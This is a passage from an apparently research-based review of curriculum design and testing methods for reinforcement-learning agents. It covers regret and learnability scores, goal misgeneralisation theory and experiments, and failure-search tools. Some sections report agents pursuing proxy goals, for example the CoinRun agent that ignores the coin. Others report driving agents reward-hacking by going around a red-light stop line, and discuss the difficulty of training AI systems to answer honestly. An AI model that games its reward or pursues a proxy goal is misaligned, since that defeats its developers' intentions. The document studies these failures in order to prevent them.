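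4. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to decrease it.

If the generator walls in the cheese, both agents and the generator get zero reward. The generator earns the most from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve those, the generator has to propose harder ones, so the difficulty rises without anyone planning it.

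The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's ability. Mead and colleagues tested PAIRED on mazes with a key and a locked door. If neither agent has learned to use a key, both fail when the door blocks the only route, and the estimated regret is zero, as in an unsolvable maze. The generator then gets no reward for proposing mazes that require the key. The protagonist did extremely badly on test mazes of this kind. On ordinary mazes it did about as well as an agent trained with domain randomisation, but took twice as long to train.

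### Replaying and editing configurations

Prioritised level replay, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, draws configurations at random instead of training a generator. It lets the agent try each configuration and scores it with an approximation of regret, then stores the highest-scoring ones and replays them often. In one version the agent learns from both new and stored configurations, and in a "robust" version it learns only from stored ones.

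How often the agent replays a stored configuration depends on the configuration's rank by score and on how long ago the agent last practised it. In the maze experiments by Mead and colleagues, which stored 8,000 mazes, the score-based part of the formula made the top maze twice as likely to be replayed as the second and 1,000 times as likely as the thousandth. The top maze received about 7% of replays, so a score that ranks the wrong mazes highest can waste much of the training.

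ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues published in 2022, also makes small random changes to high-scoring configurations, such as adding or removing a wall in a maze. If the changed maze scores well, the method stores it and may change it again. A long series of small changes can produce a maze that random sampling would almost never generate.

ACCEL may edit a maze before the agent has mastered it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, instead arrange configurations in a graph from easier to harder, and the agent moves on only when it does well enough on the current one. They choose paths through the graph at random at first and use a regret score only later, because an agent does badly almost everywhere early in training, so high regret is a poor guide to where to practise. Their method requires developers to know which changes make a configuration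 harder.

### Scores that favoured solved configurations

Replay methods usually rely on one of two scores. Both use v(s), the agent's own estimate of how much discounted reward it will still collect from state s. The first is positive value loss. At each step t, it adds up the surprises that follow:

A_t = Σ (γλ)^(k−t) × [r_k + γ·v(s_{k+1}) − v(s_k)], summed over the steps k from t onwards

Each bracket is the difference between what the agent expected and the reward it received plus its new estimate. The discount factor is γ, and λ, between 0 and 1, gives later differences less weight. The score is the average of A_t over the episode, with negative values counted as zero, so it is high when things go better than the agent expected.

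The second score, maximum Monte Carlo, averages R_max − v(s_t) over the episode, where R_max is the highest return the agent has achieved in that configuration. This resembles regret, but it can be too low or too high. If the mouse has never solved a solvable maze, R_max is zero and the score is about zero, although the true regret may be 0.98. If the mouse always takes the shortest path for a return of 0.98 but its network predicts only 0.6, the score is about 0.38, although the true regret is zero.

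Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested how well these scores work. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot with a laser scanner steers around obstacles on maps of 11 by 11 metres. They collected 2,500 maps, spread evenly across a trained agent's success rates from 0 to 100%, and compared the scores with those rates. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, but showed no relation to whether the agent succeeded only some of the time. Positive value loss was a little better, but so noisy that it ranked many maps the agent had already mastered alongside useful ones.

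As a result, agents spent much of their training on things they could already do:

| Method and score | Average success rate in stored configurations |
|---|---|
| Prioritised level replay, positive value loss | 85% |
| Prioritised level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% |

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value estimates were at fault. A robot that sees only its surroundings can't easily judge how well it will do on a map, and both scores depend on that judgement.

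### Practising what sometimes works

Their own method, sampling for learnability, doesn't use value estimates. It runs the agent on many random configurations, measures its success rate p in each, and ranks them by

learnability = p × (1 − p)

The first factor, p, is the chance that the agent experiences a success it can learn from, and the second, 1 − p, is how much it could still improve. If a single number x sets the success rate through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the gradient of p with respect to x is also p(1 − p).

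| Success rate | Regret, if the configuration is solvable and success earns 1 | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Regret and learnability are nearly equal when the agent's success rate is 0.99, but when the agent always fails in a solvable configuration, regret is at its maximum and learnability is zero. In the corridor with 20 pairs of doors, an untrained agent's learnability is about one in a million, so selecting tasks by learnability would favour almost any other task over the corridor.

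On JaxNav with one robot, the method tried 5,000 random maps after every 50 policy updates and trained on the 100 with the highest learnability. The robot succeeded on these maps 59% of the time on average, and their average learnability was 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25.

Rutherford and colleagues also introduced a tougher test. They ran each agent ten times in each of 10,000 random solvable configurations and picked out the worst few percent for that agent. They then ran the agent in those configurations again and reported only the new results, because an agent can do badly in ten attempts through bad luck alone. On JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates over the whole set, but agents trained by learnability did better on their worst maps than agents trained with domain randomisation, prioritised level replay or ACCEL did on theirs. The same was true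 in Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, although most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed test mazes.

The theory behind regret held up better than the approximations. One version of the method had the unfair advantage of choosing only from solvable maps, which it ranked by 1 − p, a score close to true regret. It did as well as learnability, but without the filter for solvable maps it did badly because it filled training with impossible ones.

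Learnability has weaknesses of its own. Its inventors tested it only in simulators without random events, where each episode either succeeds or fails. If a coin toss decides the outcome, the success rate stays at 0.5 forever, and the method keeps choosing a configuration from which the agent can learn nothing. It also gives little weight to rare failures. A configuration in which the agent crashes once in 100 attempts has about a twenty-fifth of the maximum score, and the agent would complete ten attempts in a row without crashing 90% of the time. Giving such configurations little weight is reasonable when the goal is fast learning, but less so when each crash could kill someone.

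The method is also limited to selecting from random draws. The JaxNav run with one robot had 2,250 updates, so it tried about 225,000 maps. A kind of map with a probability of one in a million has only a 20% chance of appearing among them.

### Mazes that need a key

A teacher needs a good score to pick out the rare mazes that require a key. Mead and colleagues argue that positive value loss is the wrong score because it favours mazes where the agent does better than it expected, whereas an agent that meets an unfamiliar obstacle does worse. Their replacement, maximised negative advantage, favours mazes where the agent's value estimates drop.

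Suppose the mouse's estimate of its future reward is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.8 when it sees the goal, and falls to 0.2 when it finds a locked door in the way. If the 0.8 was accurate, a better policy could have earned at least that much, so the drop of 0.6 is a rough estimate of the regret. Positive value loss gives this sequence a score of zero, because the fall of 0.6 is larger than the earlier rise of 0.3. The full formula averages such drops over many stretches of the episode. Configurations that the agent has never solved get a score of zero, because an estimate like 0.8 may have been too high.

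The researchers also developed a new kind of teacher, called DEGen. PAIRED's generator designs a whole maze and then receives a single score that doesn't identify which of its many choices mattered. DEGen's generator builds the maze while the agent walks through it, filling in squares only as they come into view. It receives part of the score at each step, and it does no work on squares that the agent never sees.

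The agents trained on mazes of three sizes and were then tested on eight hand-designed mazes in which they had to use the key. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Method | Trained on 13 by 13 | Trained on 17 by 17 | Trained on 21 by 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 52% | – | – |
| Sampling for learnability | 68% | – | – |
| Prioritised level replay, positive value loss | 3% | – | – |
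| Prioritised level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 29% | – | – |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 72% | – | – |
| Prioritised level replay, new score | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL, new score | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| DEGen, new score | 93% | 78% | 80% |

Prioritised level replay did far worse than random training when it used a poor score, presumably because it kept returning to mazes where the agent could ignore the key. A good score corrected this in small mazes. In the largest ones, random drawing produced too few useful mazes for replay to find with any score, and only DEGen still did well.

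DEGen has a large advantage at 21 by 21, but training it on the small mazes took about 26 hours, compared with about seven for prioritised level replay. Both methods got the same number of updates rather than the same computing time, so replay might have narrowed the gap with the extra hours. Using DEGen also requires knowing which settings affect what the agent currently sees, which is easy in a grid but hard in a realistic 3D scene.

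The new score isn't best in every environment either. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, ACCEL succeeded in 51% of attempts with the maximum Monte Carlo score and 21% with the new one. DEGen succeeded in 49%, and sampling for learnability in 2%. Every method failed on the same four of the 20 test puzzles. Mead and colleagues suggest that ACCEL did well because its edits could make puzzles gradually harder by adding one box at a time.

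### Measuring how much the agent learns

*PACE* replaces regret with a more direct measure of progress. The method lets the agent try a configuration, makes a trial update to its network, and measures how far the parameters move. If the update follows the gradient g with step size α, the parameters change by Δ = αg. The return then rises by approximately

g · Δ = |Δ|² / α

so a larger movement should mean more improvement. No value estimate or extra episode is necessary.

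The formula holds for a small step along the true gradient, but the actual update comes from a limited sample of experience, so chance also moves the parameters. A configuration with erratic results can therefore get a high score even if the agent learns little from it. The formula also measures improvement only in that configuration, and the same update might make the agent worse in others.

The maze results are still good. Agents trained with PACE on 15 by 15 mazes solved 72.3% of 51 by 51 mazes, which have nearly 12 times the area, and did much better than agents trained with domain randomisation, prioritised level replay or ACCEL. The comparison left out sampling for learnability and learned generators such as PAIRED. On Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight through a dungeon, *PACE* reports a score of 0.694, compared with 0.618 for the best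 rival. The confidence intervals, 0.532 to 0.850 and 0.361 to 0.832, overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

### Configurations written as code

The teachers so far can only adjust settings that a programmer has exposed. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, had a large language model write new Craftax levels as Python programs. A program can change the map, the player's equipment, the strength of enemies and the goal. The method works in a loop:

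1. It picks an earlier level that the agent completes at least half the time, and from which it has not yet derived a harder level that the agent can manage.
2. The language model receives a description of that level and the agent's success rates, and describes a new level.
3. The model turns the description into code, and a short trial run weeds out programs that crash.
4. The agent trains on new levels, on old ones with high learnability, and on the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the simulation.

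After two billion steps, the agent's average return in the ordinary game was 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best of the other methods, plain training with no teacher. Prioritised level replay and sampling for learnability could choose only among random maps, and the map doesn't determine which skills the agent has to learn first. The new agent defeated one kind of gnome in 15% of games and another in 11%, while the others never defeated either. It also made iron armour in 47% of games, while the next best agent did so in 15%.

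In further experiments, the return fell to 41.12 when the language model had neither the earlier level nor the agent's results, so variety alone didn't help. The return was 42.82 when the model could set only the goal, so most of the benefit came from changing the world, for example by giving the agent equipment it couldn't yet make. This resembles starting an episode partway through a task, except that the language model identifies useful starting points. Smaller language models also did worse.

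### When the student stops learning

Choosing good configurations helps little if the agent can no longer learn from them. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, using Kinetix, a simulator that generates two-dimensional physics tasks from shapes, joints and thrusters. Over two billion steps of prioritised level replay, the network's parameters kept growing. In the more complex tasks, its value estimates also became worse at ranking outcomes. The method uses those estimates to choose configurations, so its choices may get worse too. In the most complex tasks, it kept giving high priority to configurations that the agent almost never solved.

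A similar problem can occur even with exact regret. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse can open only one. The best policy for each maze opens the right door, but no single policy can do better than guessing across both. The mouse's regret stays at about half the reward, and a teacher that maximises regret may keep choosing these mazes even though the mouse has nothing left to learn from them.

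Obando-Ceron and colleagues changed only the student. They capped the magnitude of its network's parameters and had the student predict a probability for each range of returns instead of a single number. These changes improved results with prioritised level replay, ACCEL and sampling for learnability. On the simplest tasks, the ordinary agent's return declined between two billion and five billion training steps, while the modified agent kept improving. The changes also helped domain randomisation, which suggests that much of the trouble comes from long training in general rather than from adaptive teachers.

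*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason why agents stop improving. PPO, the learning algorithm in most of these experiments, can change the policy too much based on too little data, so the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it. In Kinetix, agents trained with standard settings stopped improving after less than ten billion steps. With more than a million simulations in parallel, the agent kept improving up to a trillion steps. The learning algorithm may therefore cause some failures that appear to be the teacher's.

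### How large were the tests?

Most of the evidence comes from small simulated worlds:

| Study | What the agents trained on | Approximate steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford and colleagues | JaxNav maps of 11 by 11 metres, one robot | 300 million |
| Mead and colleagues | Mazes of up to 21 by 21 squares | 2 billion on the largest mazes |
| *PACE* | Mazes of 15 by 15 squares; Craftax | 250 million; 1 billion |
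| Mitsides and colleagues | Craftax | 2 billion |
| Obando-Ceron and colleagues | Kinetix | 2 to 5 billion |
| Beukman and colleagues | Kinetix | 1 trillion |

Mead and colleagues describe the field's test beds as "toy small-scale environments". The trillion-step run is as long as Gigaflow's, but Beukman and colleagues credit its success to the number of parallel simulations, so the run provides little evidence about the value of any teacher.

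When a simulator has only a few settings, an adaptive method for choosing them may do little better than a fixed schedule. Ray (2026), in *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, compared methods on a racing task with two settings and a walking task with three. In the race, the best adaptive method averaged 650 points, while a fixed schedule that steadily raised the difficulty averaged 617 and caused fewer collisions. In the walking task, they averaged 127 and 117. The standard deviations were more than 130 points, so neither lead is strong evidence that the adaptive method is better. Two established adaptive methods scored lower in the race than random settings did.

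None of these studies shows that regret or learnability works at industrial scale, such as for training a commercial robot or a self-driving car. The nearest case is OpenAI's robot hand, but its automatic ranges did not target particular combinations that the agent handled badly. Gigaflow's agents learned to drive without a teacher of this kind. In an industrial simulator, the teacher would have to search far more settings, and each trial episode would usually take more computation. When sampling for learnability in Minigrid, finding useful mazes takes only about two seconds out of every 38, because a graphics processor can run 25,000 mazes at once. A detailed driving or factory simulator might run only a few scenes in those two seconds.

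## Can gaps in coverage teach an agent the wrong goal?

Adaptive training can teach an agent skills it lacks. It may also correct an agent that uses its skills to pursue the wrong goal, like the mouse that runs to an empty corner while the cheese is elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this failure, goal misgeneralisation, as one in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to be pursuing a different goal. This proxy goal called for the same behaviour as the intended one in most or all of the training configurations.

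Langosco and colleagues argue that this could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the ways AI systems can come to have goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

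### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from the coin-collecting game CoinRun, whose standard generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

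More levels from the standard generator would not have exposed the problem, because an agent that simply heads for the right-hand end finds the coin there every time.

Even with the coin moved, the success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and ran right past it, and its small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

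Because the coin always lay next to a wall, the agent might have learned to go to the wall or to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the part of its network that estimates future reward gave the highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had apparently learned different proxies.

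Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find the coin anywhere in new levels after training with it placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level. Agents needed more variety in mazes, where they kept relying on the cheese's usual location until Langosco and colleagues placed it at random within quite a large region around one corner.

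### Why ordinary training can settle for the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when ordinary training can leave such a failure in place. They call a configuration distinguishing if a policy can be perfect for the proxy goal and still fall more than some constant C short of the best return on the true goal. They call it non-distinguishing if every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in its usual corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

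Let α be the share of distinguishing configurations in training and β their share in use. Let ε be the optimisation error, meaning how far below the best possible average return training may stop. Returns lie between 0 and 1. The researchers' first theorem is that if

α ≤ ε,

then some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, yet pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and falls more than βC short on the true goal.

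The proof applies the earlier argument about rare mazes to a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing configurations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α.

For example, suppose that α is 0.001 and that every maze has a 20-step route to the cheese, worth a return of 0.98. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0.98 in 999 mazes out of 1,000 and about zero in the other one, so its average is 0.00098 below that of a perfect mouse. A mouse that always finds the cheese but wastes one step in every maze also falls 0.00098 short, because the discount factor is 0.999. The two mice therefore have the same average return in training. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the wasteful mouse still earns about 0.98 per maze, but the corner-running mouse earns almost nothing.

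The theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training will find it. In the experiment described earlier, the mouse still ran to the corner when α was 0.01. At that α, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return as much as wasting about ten steps in every maze, and a well-trained mouse presumably wastes far fewer. So imprecise training alone probably doesn't explain the failure, and the proxy must also have been easier to learn.

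A variant of the task supports this explanation. In most of its training mazes the cheese lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. To make the dish easier to notice, the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when mazes that separated the cheese from the dish were rare. With the extra copies, training was much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish.

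### What changes when training minimises the worst regret

The second theorem concerns policies that come within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the aim of the game between teacher and student described earlier. Such a policy falls at most ε short of the best average return in use, whatever α and β are. The proof is short:

1. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can take the shortest path in every maze. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
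2. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every maze.
3. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the policy's average regret over any mixture of mazes is also at most ε.

The mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of 0.98 whenever the cheese is somewhere else, 20 steps away. A teacher that maximises regret can train it only on such mazes, however rare they were in the original distribution. With this teacher, an ε of 0.001 allows about one wasted step in any maze, whereas with ordinary training it allowed complete failure in one maze out of 1,000.

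Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse. Any policy whose return is within ε of the best under every mixture of configurations must meet the minimax-regret condition. If the teacher finds configurations that are only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret the teacher misses.

The guarantee depends on a condition that is very hard to meet. Many training runs might come within 0.001 of the best average return, but coming that close in every one of about 10^54 mazes is much harder. The theorem doesn't show that any practical method can do this, so the researchers also ran experiments.

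### Three tests in grid worlds

The experiments used three tasks, each with a training distribution that mixed ordinary and distinguishing mazes in varying shares.

| Task | Ordinary training maze | Distinguishing maze | Share at which domain randomisation became reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
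| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third task, the mouse earns 1 point for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

The researchers compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, prioritised level replay and ACCEL. They tested two versions of each regret-based method. One estimated the best possible return in a maze from the highest return the agent had achieved there, and the other computed it exactly.

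In the corner task, every regret-based method learned to find the cheese when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, and some needed far fewer. ACCEL with exact answers worked in all three tasks at every share above zero. At the lowest share, one in 100,000, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing mazes in a full run of the corner task, but it could learn from so few because its edits turned them into many similar ones.

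The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train as domain randomisation on the two cheese tasks, 80 minutes instead of 40. Training domain randomisation for longer helped only a little. In the dish task, with 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million, it gradually corrected the failure at a share of one in 1,000, but at lower shares it still did worse than most regret-based methods had after 200 million steps.

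The regret-based methods failed in some cases too. ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation on keys and chests when it estimated regret from the agent's highest return so far. An agent rarely earns a high return by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the estimate was too low and the teacher passed over mazes the agent needed to train on.

The researchers kept the walls and starting square fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions. Some mice could find it in many positions but not in others, so their worst-case regret was still high.

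When training included no distinguishing mazes, the standard version of ACCEL could not create any, because its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. A version whose edits could move the cheese anywhere prevented the failure even then. The developers still have to let edits change the cheese's position, which is easy in this maze but requires some idea of what the agent might confuse with its goal.

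### Unseen facts and wrong rewards

The second theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the configuration. When it can't, as in the earlier example of cheese behind one of two identical doors, the worst-case regret is always at least about half the reward. A policy can then meet the minimax condition even if its regret is that large in mazes it could have solved perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) proposes a refinement for cases where the teacher gets stuck on such configurations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a similar refinement, which goes on to reduce regret in the remaining configurations, could restore the guarantee.

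The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing configurations, or a regret-based teacher may make the problem worse. The driving agents in Tartu, for example, avoided a red-light penalty by driving around the stop line. If that detour earns more reward than waiting, a car that waits has positive regret. The teacher would then choose more junctions where the detour is possible, and the cars would practice it more.

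*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, that developers could allow for flawed rewards by specifying a range for how closely the reward tracks what they want, then minimising the worst regret over that range. According to the paper, the main difficulty would be estimating how often a policy visits each state.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to measuring performance only by regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, because a shortfall can be harmless or disastrous. They would also compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. For example, if a reward counts only finished tasks, a robot that stands still has the same regret as one that wrecks the kitchen and finishes nothing. A more complete reward would separate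 them, but developers can't tell from the regret bound that their reward is incomplete.

Sometimes nobody can supply the right reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that should answer questions honestly, including questions about facts its developers can't observe. The proxy goal is to give answers that the evaluators would judge to be true. The two goals differ where the evaluators would be mistaken, and in those cases they can't reward the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

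Simulators can partly avoid this problem, because the program that computes the reward can use facts hidden from the agent and any human observer. This helps only with facts that the developers thought to simulate.

### Which proxy will an agent learn?

If developers can't produce configurations that distinguish between possible goals, they can still try to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes that contained a single object of a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with another object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

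Training had given the agents no reason to prefer one object to another in these tests, but their choices were quite consistent. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs set aside for testing. Shape generally mattered more than colour.

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A simple rule about shape and colour therefore can't predict which proxy an agent will learn.

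Brown and Young had more success with a small model that simulates how an agent's preferences change during training. It predicted the preferences well, even for types of training they hadn't used to fit it. But they tested it only on objects in 8 by 8 mazes, where they already knew which features might matter. Developers of a driving agent would first have to work out which features of a road the agent could mistake for its goal.

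The order of training also mattered. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second object shared none of the features involved. When the two objects had the same colour, the agent came to value that colour more and learned less about the new shape. Adding distinguishing configurations late in training may therefore work less well than including them from the start.

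## How do testers find the situations in which an agent fails?

Developers have to find a failure before they can correct it, whether the agent lacks a skill or pursues the wrong goal. In a failure search, a tester tries to find a configuration on which the trained agent fails, using as few simulated episodes as possible. The tester picks a configuration, runs the agent on it, and uses the result to choose the next one.

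### The cost of testing at random

The simplest search is to draw random configurations until the agent fails. If the agent fails with probability p in each episode, this takes 1/p episodes on average. Uesato and colleagues measured this number in two tasks, with five agents in each. In one task, the humanoid had to stay standing, and the configuration was its starting pose. In the other, agents drove around randomly generated tracks in the racing simulator TORCS, and hitting a wall counted as a failure.

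Random testing needed an average of 1,000 episodes, or 2.7 hours, to find one failure in the median driving agent, and 110,000 episodes, or 77 hours, to find one in the median humanoid. A team that tested this humanoid for 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls, and might conclude that it never falls. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, the team would need about 330,000 episodes, more than in the agent's entire training.

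Testers can often save time by retesting the agent on the configurations where it failed during training, starting with the most recent. Finding a failure this way took 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid, but the method can also find nothing. One of the five humanoids no longer fell from any pose that had once made it fall, though it still fell from others. In the driving task, the test generator could produce fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks, and the agents no longer crashed on any of those.

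### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues built a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates from the configuration alone how likely the agent is to fail. If the predictor were perfect, testers could easily find a failure by running the agent repeatedly on the configuration where it is most likely to fail.

The hard part is training the predictor, which needs examples of failures. The finished humanoid falls so rarely that collecting even 300 would take 33 million episodes. But the humanoid fell much more often when it was still learning, and those falls cost nothing extra to record. The method therefore works like this:

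1. During training, it records every starting configuration, whether the agent failed, and which version of the agent was acting. The record of the version includes how much random noise training added to the actions.
2. It trains the predictor to estimate the probability of failure from the configuration and the version.
3. It draws a batch of random configurations and computes the estimate for each.
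4. It runs the finished agent on the configuration with the highest estimate.
5. If the agent succeeds, it draws a new batch and tries again.

Suppose that one configuration in 1,000 makes the agent fail, and that the predictor ranks configurations perfectly. A random test then has a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. If the tester instead draws 1,000 random configurations and simulates only the one ranked most likely to fail, the chance is 63%, because that is how often a batch of 1,000 contains at least one failure. Computing 1,000 estimates usually takes far less time than simulating even a few episodes. Drawing a new batch for each episode also limits the effect of errors in the predictor, because the tester doesn't keep simulating the same wrongly ranked configuration.

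Uesato and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why failures of a weaker agent can say something about a stronger one. Suppose the probability of failure is a product,

f(x, v) = g(x) × h(v)

where g(x) is the difficulty of configuration x and h(v) is the weakness of version v. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the finished agent, it provides 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn g. The value of h for the finished agent is still hard to learn, but the search doesn't need it. Multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

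The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to find a failure, for the median agent, with the range over the five agents in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | found none | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

Finding a fall took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. The predictor could beat random testing only because the humanoid was more likely to fall from some poses than from others.

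### Making a configuration worse step by step

Picking from random batches still depends on the random generator. If a dangerous combination of settings turns up once in a million draws, a batch of a few thousand will rarely contain it, however good the predictor. Indago, the tool presented in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, starts from one configuration and keeps changing it:

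1. It takes the training log and discards the earliest part, when the agent acts almost at random and fails whatever the configuration.
2. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability of failure. Failures count for more than successes, since otherwise the classifier could do well by always predicting success.
3. It starts from a random configuration, or from one on which the agent failed in training.
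4. It makes several changed copies, rejects changes that break the simulator's rules, and keeps the version with the highest estimate.
5. It repeats the last step until time runs out, and only then runs the agent.

Indago can use hill climbing or a genetic algorithm, which works on a whole population of configurations and sometimes combines parts of two. To decide what to change, Indago can compute how strongly the classifier's output depends on each setting and then adjust the most influential one. In a parking task, for example, the classifier might be most sensitive to the direction the car faces at the start. Indago would then turn the car away from its parking space, which makes the manoeuvre harder.

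The researchers tested Indago on parking, a walking humanoid and a car on a winding road. Overall, it found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method of choosing from random batches. By a cluster-based measure, the failing configurations were 78% more diverse, and the agent's behaviour in them was 74% more diverse.

The classifiers behind these results were not very accurate. On held-out parking data, only 24% of the configurations the classifier marked as failures were failures, and it missed 83% of the real failures. This was enough because the search uses the classifier only to estimate which changes make failure more likely. When the training log contained too few failures even for that, the researchers used measures of how close the agent came to failing, such as how near the humanoid's body came to the height that counts as a fall.

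### Imagining the whole episode

These predictors go straight from a configuration to a probability. They ignore everything that happened during the episode, although the training log usually contains it. DreamTest, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses those records to train a world model, a simulator learned from data. It scores a configuration in three steps:

1. The world model starts from the configuration and predicts the agent's first action, what happens next, the agent's next action, and so on. This involves neither the real simulator nor the real agent.
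2. At each step it also estimates the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. The score of an imagined episode is the sum, over all steps, of these two numbers multiplied together.
3. The model imagines several episodes for each configuration and averages their scores.

Suppose an imagined drive has a 30% chance of ending at a sharp bend, where the failure estimate is 0.9, and a 70% chance of ending at the finish, where it is 0.1. The score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Any search algorithm can then look for configurations with high scores, as Indago does with its classifier.

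Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 runs in the real simulator and counted the failures it found, excluding configurations already recorded as failures in the training log. Each predictor was an average of ten separately trained models. The table shows the mean over ten repetitions.

| Task | DreamTest, best search | Other predictors, best search | Better of random testing and MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
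| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| Road driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

DreamTest's lead on the humanoid could be due to chance. The comparison in the last column is also slightly unfair to MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues' fuzzer. A fuzzer learns by running tests, and 50 tests give it little to learn from, whereas the predictors start with thousands of recorded episodes.

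Imagining the episode helped most when the outcome depended on a long interaction. For comparison, the researchers had the same trained network score configurations directly, without imagining the episode. They measured how well each version ranked failures ahead of successes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the road, the score fell from 0.39 with imagining to 0.18 without it. For the humanoid, it hardly changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

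The imagined episodes don't have to be accurate in detail. An imagined car sometimes drives on past the point where the real one crashes, which lowers its score, but the ranking can still be right. The computing time is also moderate. Training one model took 20 minutes to an hour, and ranking 3,000 configurations with ten models took about 30 seconds.

Xu and colleagues also found a problem with the data behind all these predictors. A training log records what an agent did during training, and the finished agent may behave differently. When they reran most of the logged configurations with the finished agents, the outcome changed in 2% of cases for parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for the road. Failures are so rare in parking that even a 2% change affected most of them. The finished agent passed 71 of the roughly 120 configurations logged as failures, and failed 20 logged as passes. Earlier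 studies had judged their predictors against the outcomes in the training logs.

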